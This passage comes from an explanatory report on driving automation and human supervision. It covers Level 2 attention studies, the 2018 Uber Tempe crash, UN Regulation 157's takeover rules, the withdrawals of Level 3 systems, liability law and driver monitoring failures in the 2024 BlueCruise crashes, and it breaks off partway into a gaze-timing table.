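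The evidence on trust is weaker than it looks. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they gave that rating afterwards, when hitting an obstacle had given them a reason to say they trusted the car. Some may also have assumed that the experimenters would not let them crash. Attention and expectation were not fully separate either. Pipkorn and colleagues report an earlier analysis of the same drives, in which 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. These drivers were looking at the road when they needed to act, but they may already have been relying on the car to respond.

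The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also measured looking and acting separately. It found only one isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, reported as possibly due to chance. But drivers using Level 2 made their first manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision than when driving by hand.

A takeover request makes it clear to the driver that the car will not deal with the situation. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports a second test-track experiment in which the car issued such a request shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver took over, nobody collided, and they drove about as well as after manual driving. The automated stretches lasted less than 15 minutes, so the result may not hold for a long commute. It also applies only to hazards the car recognises.

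### What drivers do in Level 2 cars

Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. They expressed each difference between Level 2 and manual driving as a standardised mean change, which can be read like Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Size of difference | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | More with Level 2 |
| Non-driving activities, all studies | 0.28 | More with Level 2 |
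| Non-driving activities, simulators only | 0.76 | More with Level 2 |
| Non-driving activities, real roads only | 0.11 | Not statistically significant |
| Mental workload | 0.04 | Not statistically significant |

The finding on gaze is the most secure because it shows no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel, where they may have been checking the automation, but they also looked more at other places off the road.

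The overall difference in workload between manual and Level 2 driving is almost zero, but the results vary with the measure used and whether people had a side task. With a side task, people rated manual driving as more demanding than Level 2 driving (0.58), but without one they rated the two about the same. Reaction-time tests suggested a slightly higher workload with the automation on (0.13), and bodily measures such as heart rate showed no difference. Slow reactions are hard to interpret because they can come from having too much to do or too little. Still, the results count against the idea that supervising a car is more restful than driving it, and make it harder to explain drivers' wandering gaze as a result of automation leaving them with spare mental capacity.

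The difference in non-driving activities depends heavily on three simulator samples. It nearly disappears on real roads, perhaps because people are more careful when a crash could hurt them, and perhaps because many had an experimenter in the car. Studies of people who use the technology for weeks or months avoid some of these problems. Reagan and colleagues (2021, summarised by Vasta and Biondi) followed ten drivers for four weeks. They found no overall difference in non-driving activities, but phone handling under Level 2 rose only in the later part of the driving.

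Vasta and Biondi report other long-term results that are similarly mixed. In one study, researchers recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. When using Level 2 automation, the drivers spent more total time looking away from the road and browsed their phones more. Their longest glances away also lasted longer, but their average glance did not. Another project found more visual and manual distractions under Level 2 in a sample of 30 drivers, but no difference in a sample of 120. In two other road studies, it was drivers with Level 2 experience who spent more time on other tasks when the automation was on.

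Together these results suggest that drivers look away more as they get used to the automation, so an experiment with newcomers may understate the effect. But the samples are small, and people choose when to switch the automation on. If they do so mostly on quiet motorways, where they would look away more anyway, the automation does not cause the whole difference.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but until the system was ready, a paid operator sat in the driver's seat with much the same duty as a Level 2 driver.

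In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console. The car is travelling at about 71 km/h. |
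| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object. The software predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then moving along the next lane. |
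| 1.5 | The software again sees an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it. |
| 1.2 | The software sees a bicycle directly in the car's path. It can no longer steer round it and begins a one-second hold on braking. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The hold ends. An alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gently. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel. |
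| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 63 km/h. |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

Uber had introduced the hold on braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the software waited one second. During that second it checked the hazard, and the operator was supposed to take over but got no alert. If the car could still avoid the crash after that, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking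 hard to reduce the impact.

Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system active, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

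The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone before setting off. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time.

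The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. In a police test at night, an officer could see a stand-in pedestrian from 194 metres, but the officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew somebody was there. An operator at full speed would also have had to decide whether the car was about to respond by itself. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and Victor and colleagues' experiment shows how easily drivers can misjudge this.

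The board described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had placed the phone before the trip began, so her distraction was also a deliberate choice. Complacency may still have made that choice seem safe, since she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could later reclassify as a misdemeanour, according to LAist. The safety board also named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it listed other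 contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight.

### Whether training and pay solve the problem

The Tempe operator was trained and paid to watch the car, so her case counts against the argument that such people would supervise properly where ordinary drivers do not. Her three weeks of training covered the system's limits and emergency handling, and Uber's course included practice with dummies that stepped into the road. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and could fire them for using a phone. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

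Uber did little to check that operators were following these rules. Managers rarely looked at recordings from the in-car camera, and usually only did so after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash. Even these sparse checks identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Because the checks mostly followed reports, we can't tell from this number how common phone use was.

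Uber had also stopped putting two people in each test car. Until the autumn of 2017, one watched the road and the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car. A second person could have spotted Herzberg, and the operator might have been less willing to stream a show with a colleague beside her.

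Professional supervisors can take over quickly in some cases. Google's test drivers did so when the automation failed. About 19 minutes before the crash, the Tempe operator took control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging. The crash happened when she failed to notice a problem without a prompt, the part of the job that Bainbridge thought people did worst.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Operators could spend at most four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second hold and capped the speed at 40 km/h. These measures made it easier for operators to stay attentive and reduced how much the car depended on their attention.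 The owner of a Level 2 car usually has no trained colleague in the next seat and no supervisor reviewing the recordings, so most of that support would have to come from the car.

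## Choosing the occupant's job and the car's fallback

Before adding cameras or warnings, a designer has to decide whether the person in the driver's seat will supervise, stand by or ride. If that person has less to do, the car must be able to do more on its own when something goes wrong.

### Three jobs compared

| | Constant supervisor (Level 2) | Fallback-ready user (Level 3) | Passenger (Level 4) |
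| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the occupant may do | Watch the road, in some cars with hands off the wheel | Read, write messages or watch a film, but awake and in the driver's seat | Anything, including sleep |
| What catches a hazard the automation misses | The driver, with emergency braking as a backup | Only the car's other safety systems, such as emergency braking | Only the car's other safety systems |
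| What speaks for it | It needs cheaper sensors and works on more roads and at higher speeds | The occupant gets some time back, and the car can ask for help at its limits | Safety does not depend on a handover |
| How it fails | The driver stops watching, or watches and expects the car to act | The user responds late, badly or not at all | The car stops in a bad place, or makes a mistake that nobody aboard can correct |

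A Level 3 user gives little protection against hazards that the car fails to detect. If the car misses a strip of torn tyre in its lane, it sends no takeover request, and a user who is reading is unlikely to notice the tyre. A Level 3 car therefore has to detect hazards about as reliably as a Level 4 car in the same conditions. The user can help when the car recognises a situation it cannot handle, such as roadworks without lane markings, but the car has to keep driving until the user is ready.

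Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the safety of a Level 2 car, where a person is supposed to check everything, depends on whether that person can intervene effectively, which is hard to ensure. He adds that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems, and drivers who overestimate the car's abilities may stop paying attention. Constant supervision suits an assistant that needs correcting every few minutes better than a car that makes a dangerous mistake once a year.

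Making the occupant a passenger removes the handover, but the car must then reach safety on its own after any failure, including the loss of a sensor or part of its steering. So far, regulators have allowed this only within narrow limits. Germany permits Level 4 cars only in operating areas that the authorities have approved, and EU type approval covers them only in small series of up to 1,500 vehicles, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste).

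### What UN Regulation 157 asks of a Level 3 car

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) gives the most detailed public description of the fallback-ready user's job. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without driver input. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the underlying agreement.

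**Operating conditions.** The system may run only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit rose from 60 to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to stop. The manufacturer must base the car's top automated speed on how far ahead its sensors can reliably recognise a target, allowing for their deterioration with age.

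The system is off each time the car starts, and the user has to switch it on deliberately. It switches on only if the user is belted and available, the weather and road are suitable, the self-check has found no fault, and the data recorder is working. If any of these conditions stops being met during the drive, the car normally has to issue a takeover request at once.

**Checking that the user is available.** The car must issue a takeover request if the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also check for signs that the user could take over, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the user, and if the user does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

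A user who falls asleep could therefore go 45 seconds before the regulation requires the car to make a request, although a car that detects closed eyes may react much sooner. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 1.6 kilometres in that time. It is still driving itself, so this is dangerous only if it needs the user during those seconds. The check is also easy to pass. Someone absorbed in a film blinks and moves their head, so they count as available, but they may know nothing about the traffic.

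**Issuing the request.** The car's obligations depend on whether it could have known about the problem in advance. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on its route, it must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. Suppose it is travelling at 130 km/h, waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use for such a stop. It covers 361 metres while waiting and 163 while braking, so it must issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

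The car has to issue the request as soon as it detects a technical fault or an unplanned event, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The regulation cannot guarantee any particular distance in these cases.

**The ten seconds.** If the user does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The sequence for a user who never responds looks like this:

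| Time after the request | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, shuts off films and other activities on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration or another signal the user can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
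| Usually 13 s at the earliest | Starts moving to another lane or the hard shoulder, if it can |
| Standstill | Switches the automation off, keeps the hazard lights on and stays put until someone drives it away |

Regulation 157 guarantees that the car will normally keep driving for at least ten seconds while the user gets ready. If traffic stops ahead during that time, the car must still brake for it. The ten seconds therefore differ from the time budget in the takeover experiments, where the car usually left the hazard to the driver, so a late response meant a crash. Under the regulation, a late response should usually mean an unnecessary stop. This is why a ten-second rule can be workable even though some people in simulators took longer than that to respond.

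Severe failures, such as the loss of the power supply or a vital control unit, are the exception. The car may then begin to stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it no longer meets all the other requirements. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures count as severe. They should be very rare, but when they happen, neither the car nor the user can be relied on.

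When a collision is imminent, the car has to act without waiting for anyone. Regulation 157 defines an imminent collision as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². The car may then brake as hard as it can, swerve, or both. It may delay switching off automated driving until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or ignore a steering or pedal input that would itself cause a crash.

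The regulation gives a formula for how well the car must cope when another vehicle cuts in. It has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

*v*<sub>rel</sub> / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take hold. If the car is doing 100 km/h and a van moves in front of it at 70 km/h, the difference is 8.3 m/s and the formula gives about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of less than nine metres. That is far shorter than an average takeover, so a user could not have helped. The van must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

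The United Nations text says that a car may not avoid every collision outside the cases it specifies, but it forbids the system to switch itself off in those other cases. This ban matters, as Uber's Tempe car showed when it held back braking for one second.

The user can end automated driving at any time by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. After a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel also works, but only if the car confirms that the user is looking at the road or mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. Once the user has taken over, the car must not switch to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise, a user who thought they had taken over might unknowingly be supervising a second system.

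These duties leave the user a modest role. The car avoids collisions, and the user mainly keeps it from having to stop.

### Why stopping in the lane is dangerous

A minimal risk manoeuvre is less risky than driving on blindly, but it does not make the car safe, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is one of the hazards that drivers and automated systems handle worst.

Suppose a Level 3 car is crawling through a traffic jam. Its user has fallen asleep, the car stops in its lane, and the jam ahead clears. Traffic soon approaches from behind at 120 km/h. A driver who rounds a bend and first sees the stopped car 100 metres ahead, responds in 1.23 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² will still hit it at about 60 km/h. Many drivers will respond more slowly, and some will expect their Level 2 automation to brake for them.

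The occupants are also at risk whether they stay in the car, which others may hit, or get out among moving traffic, and one of them may have failed to respond because of illness. Several cars may stop at once, since rain that is too heavy for one car's sensors will probably be too heavy for those of similar cars nearby.

Regulation 157 requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest. If it can change lanes, that may be the hard shoulder or an emergency refuge. To get there, it may make an approaching vehicle brake slightly harder than in an ordinary lane change, aiming for no more than 3.7 m/s² instead of 3.0 m/s². But a car limited to 60 km/h need not be able to change lanes, and may stop in its lane. That is a fair compromise in a dense jam, where everyone is moving slowly, but a poor one just after the jam clears, when traffic is speeding up.

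The regulation allows the car to slow down gradually after the request. The car may not stop during the ten seconds unless something is in its way or, at very low speed, a braking jolt meant to rouse the user brings it to a halt. A designer has to weigh the extra time that slowing gives the user against the risk of being hit from behind, because a car doing 50 km/h is an obstacle to others doing 120. The better solution is a car that can reach the shoulder from any lane, even with one sensor out of action, but building one requires most of a Level 4 motorway system.

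### New UN rules, adopted but not yet in force

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted much broader rules for automated driving, in two versions with the same technical requirements. One is a new regulation, number 185, for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation for countries outside that arrangement, including the United States, Canada and China.

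Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations notice of 30 July (2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will be considered adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. That points to the end of January 2027, and CTV News reported that a UN official also expected it in January. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation would take effect in roughly a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer.

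The new UN rules for automated driving leave out driver assistance, which Regulation 171 covers for Level 2. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a fallback user from systems that do not. A car that relies on a fallback user must verify that the person is ready before handing over control. If no one is ready or no one responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

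How good that state must be was still under discussion in the spring. Draft guidance had suggested that one class of system could meet a lower standard because a user was there to help. A proposal recorded in SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would correct this by requiring cars to aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules when they leave their operating conditions, whether or not they have a fallback user.

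Regulators will also judge the new systems differently. Regulation 157 contains many specific figures, such as the ten seconds and the cut-in formula. According to meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the new rules rely less on strict pass-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a structured argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale. They use a competent human driver as the benchmark.

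This suits systems that must work in more situations than any list of tests could cover. It also leaves more to the judgement of whoever assesses the manufacturer's argument, including its assumptions about how quickly users respond. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, described the regulations as the start of an evolving framework, not the definitive validation of the technology. Regulation 157 remains, and was among the many existing rules up for amendment at the same session, according to the Council of the EU.

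### The rise and withdrawal of Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Two German carmakers have sold cars with limited Level 3 features to the public, and both dropped those features from their renewed flagship models in 2026.

| | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | S-Class and EQS | 7 Series |
| Introduced in Germany | 2022 | March 2024 |
| Top speed in Germany | 60 km/h, raised to 95 km/h at the end of 2024 | 60 km/h |
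| Other conditions | In the US, some motorways in California and Nevada, by day, in good weather and with readable lane markings, up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | German motorways with separated carriageways, including in the dark |
| Price | $2,500 a year in the US | €6,000 |

BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* suggested that drivers could edit emails, concentrate on a phone call or stream videos on the central display. They had to be ready to drive again whenever the car signalled, and if they did not respond, the car would come to a controlled stop. The company presented the system as a way to use time in slow commuter traffic, which is where it worked.

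Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot in January 2026, shortly before it presented the revised S-Class. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, quotes a company spokesman who called the benefit to customers small and expected a more useful system in two or three years. BMW made a similar decision for the 7 Series that was due in April, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

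Cost was the other problem. Both systems used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and was expensive to fit. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* compares the €6,000 price of Level 3 with €1,450 for the Level 2 package in BMW's iX3. Level 3 let drivers look away from the road in traffic jams, while the cheaper package helped them drive for the whole journey. Dnistran reports that Mercedes also ended its contract with its lidar supplier, Luminar, because Luminar had not met the requirements.

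Some people in the industry had long thought that the handover was the deeper problem. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, gave up a motorway system that relied on handovers after filming test users, some of whom napped or played with their phones. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive at the time, said in 2017 that people who had lost track of the traffic found it hard to take over. The company chose to build cars that did not need occupants to take over.

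Neither German company gave this as its reason, and neither withdrawal followed a reported series of failed handovers. The direct evidence therefore favours cost and demand, but the handover helps to explain both. The user may need ten seconds or more to take over, so the car must handle whatever happens in that time and then stop by itself, which takes expensive sensors and backup systems. The buyer also gets less for the money than a passenger would, because the user must stay awake, belted and close to the wheel. Regulation alone did not hold the speed down in Europe, since the UN limit had been 130 km/h for three years. To drive at that speed, a car would have had to recognise obstacles further away and change lanes in order to stop.

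China moved in the opposite direction in December 2025, when its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars for designated roads. A Changan model may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing, and a model from BAIC's Arcfox brand at up to 80 km/h on expressways in Beijing. These limits are close to those that German buyers found unattractive, so the approvals do not yet show that anyone has solved the commercial problem. General Motors plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. The system's prospects will depend partly on whether it works at normal motorway speeds, where it would save people more time but a failed handover would do more harm.

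### Who answers for a failure

Legal responsibility usually depends first on the job the person was given. Someone using a Level 2 system is still driving, and so is responsible for the car's behaviour much as any other driver is. The manufacturer can sometimes be liable too.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe whose occupants were standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and a further $200 million, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot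 Crash*. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The parties dispute whether a manufacturer is still partly responsible when the driver was obviously careless. Benavides's estate and Angulo argue that Tesla misled McGee about the safety of Autopilot and that the car had defects (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness alone. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in November it was still urging the appeals court to throw the verdict out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the outcome is open. For now, the case shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a Level 2 driver's inattention even when the driver plainly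 broke the rules.

At Level 3, someone has to define when responsibility passes from the car to the person. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this by creating a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in a position to control an authorised car while it drives itself. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) explains that they remain responsible for other things, such as the car's roadworthiness and resuming control when asked. A separate body, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for how the car drives.

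The protection ends when the car has issued a takeover request and the transition period, the time allowed for responding, has run out. There are some safeguards for users:

- If the car does something wrong and the user then takes over, the user is liable for the result only if their own driving fell below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.
- A user who misses the deadline keeps the protection if the offence results from the car's breach of certain conditions of its authorisation.
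- The Act treats the user as the driver for other purposes, but does not treat the car's actions as the user's own when they were not.

The words "in the circumstances" will matter a great deal, because someone who looked up from an email two seconds before a crash cannot drive like someone who has been watching the road for an hour. Steering can take more than half a minute to settle after a driver takes over. The Act does not specify how much allowance a court should make for this. A user who claims the protection must also prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended, which may be difficult without the car's data.

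After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the protection also excludes any offence that arises from where the car has stopped if the user voluntarily leaves it there. Someone who walks away from a car stranded in a motorway lane might have to argue that they did not leave it voluntarily, even though walking away may be sensible. None of these provisions was in force when the Act passed, and in 2025 the government expected to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

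Under the German Road Traffic Act, as reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, whoever switches on a Level 3 system and uses it to control the car still counts as its driver, even while not driving by hand. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the car signals them to. According to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, this means "without culpable hesitation", judged case by case. This standard gives a court more room than the British deadline does to consider what the user was doing, but it gives the user less certainty beforehand.

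This difference matters less for people injured in a crash. Germany also holds the car's owner liable even if the owner was not at fault, and requires insurance for that liability, so a victim need not first establish whether the person or the software was driving. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe this protection as complete and say the remaining difficulty is how insurers and manufacturers divide the cost. Britain likewise has insurers pay victims first.

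Blame is a separate question from compensation, and Elish's term "moral crumple zone" concerns blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. She drew the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the errors of the people at the controls.

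The Tempe crash partly fits the pattern, because prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, whose decisions had contributed to the crash. But she had also chosen to stream a television show, and McGee could have left his phone on the floor. The idea is most useful for asking how much the person could have changed the outcome, and it does not excuse everyone behind a wheel.

On that test, a Level 3 user who has just been asked to take over is in the worst position. They are formally responsible, or about to be, when their grasp of the traffic is at its weakest of the whole journey. A manufacturer can protect them by having the car keep avoiding collisions until the user is demonstrably in control, and by having the car record when it issued the request, what it could detect and what the user did.

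At Level 4, the passenger has no driving duty. According to a legal summary by SHMA, a car in Britain that runs without a user-in-charge needs both a licensed operator to oversee it and a body responsible for its driving. Germany requires "technical supervision", which the parliament's researchers list as a new party that can be held liable. Blame could then fall on someone in a control room who is responsible for a car they cannot see directly.

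## Checking that the driver is watching the road

Drivers tend to look away more when a Level 2 car does the steering, so many cars have a driver monitoring system, which estimates attention from what the driver's hands or eyes are doing. In two fatal crashes in early 2024, such a system classed the drivers as attentive just before they hit stationary cars at motorway speed.

### What the sensors measure

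The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures the twisting force the driver applies to the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car warns the driver to hold the wheel. In the hands-on version of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, the first warning comes after 15 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

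The steering-wheel sensor detects force, so a driver resting both hands lightly on the wheel on a straight road may still get a warning. It doesn't detect where the driver is looking, and someone holding the wheel firmly may be reading a message. The method can also leave long gaps between detections. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla steered itself for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time.

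The newer method uses a camera facing the driver and software that estimates gaze direction from the position of the driver's head and eyes. Ford's system assigns each estimate to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the centre screen, a side window or the footwell, and counts only gaze at the windscreen as watching the road. This is much more direct evidence of attention than force on the wheel, and it allows a car to offer hands-free driving.

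| | Steering torque | Camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measures | Force on the wheel | Direction of the head and eyes |
| Infers | The driver is holding the wheel and is ready to steer | The driver is watching the road |
| Misses | Where the driver is looking | Whether something blocks the driver's view, and whether the driver takes in what is there |

Neither method detects a driver who is daydreaming, or one who sees an obstacle but expects the car to brake, as happened in Victor and colleagues' experiments. A camera can detect signs of sleepiness, such as long blinks, but only if its software looks for them. Ford designed its system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or alcohol impairment. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from unsteady steering, but it doesn't work when BlueCruise is on because the driver isn't steering.

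### The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise, its hands-free driving system, switched on. It hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver was following directions, shown on the car's centre screen, to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, there was little traffic, and the Honda was in view from about 396 metres away, or 12 seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes 79 metres, so he had more than nine seconds to notice the Honda and start braking. A driver ahead of him had already changed lanes to avoid it.

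Police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment. That may explain why he had stopped there, but the NTSB could not determine the reason.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise switched on hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on a motorway in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had apparently broken down, and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. The Ford's driver, who was 23, had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further.

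Her car was also doing 117 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h. The bend and crest in the road limited her view to about 160 metres. At her speed, a driver braking hard had 2.6 seconds to notice the Elantra and respond, compared with 6.6 seconds at the limit. She may have had less than 2.6 seconds, because another car had swerved round the stopped vehicles shortly before, and the investigators could not tell how long it had hidden them.

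The monitoring system recorded the driver looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and classed her as attentive with high confidence. The one picture its camera saved, from two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object that was probably a phone. Investigators seated another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone in his line of sight to the road. The system consistently recorded him looking at the windscreen. The camera films the driver's face, so it cannot detect what is between the face and the windscreen.

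Her phone use is still an inference, because her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash and nobody was able to examine the phone. Alcohol, speed and distraction may each have been enough to delay her response, and the NTSB does not try to separate their effects.

### Why neither car braked

Both cars had automatic emergency braking switched on, but it didn't apply the brakes in either. Ford's system brakes for a stationary vehicle only when the radar and camera together indicate an obstacle with the highest level of confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 metres away, with a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds.

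BlueCruise's cruise control did not help either, because Ford had designed it not to slow down for any vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving if the car was travelling above 105 km/h. At that speed the car has to detect a stopped vehicle from far away, and at that distance a sign or a bridge can look much the same to its sensors. Ford wanted to avoid sudden, unnecessary braking. The choice is defensible, and Ford considers it normal for the industry. But it left the driver as the main protection against a stopped car on a fast road, and the owner's manual did not mention the speed limit on this function.

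A US rule that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require emergency braking systems to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 100 km/h, both by day and in the dark. At up to 145 km/h, they must at least apply the brakes. The NTSB calculated that if such a system had started braking hard 44 metres before the Honda in San Antonio, the car would have hit it at about 63 km/h. According to a study of American crashes, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 percent at the car's original speed and less than 1 percent at 63 km/h.

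### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The San Antonio car saved readings of the driver's gaze five times a second for the five seconds before impact. The table compares two ways of timing the same glances. Ford's timer measured how long the driver had been looking away without a break, and the car gave an alert when the timer reached five seconds. The last column adds up all the time he spent looking away.

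| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Duration | Ford's timer at the end | Total time off the road |
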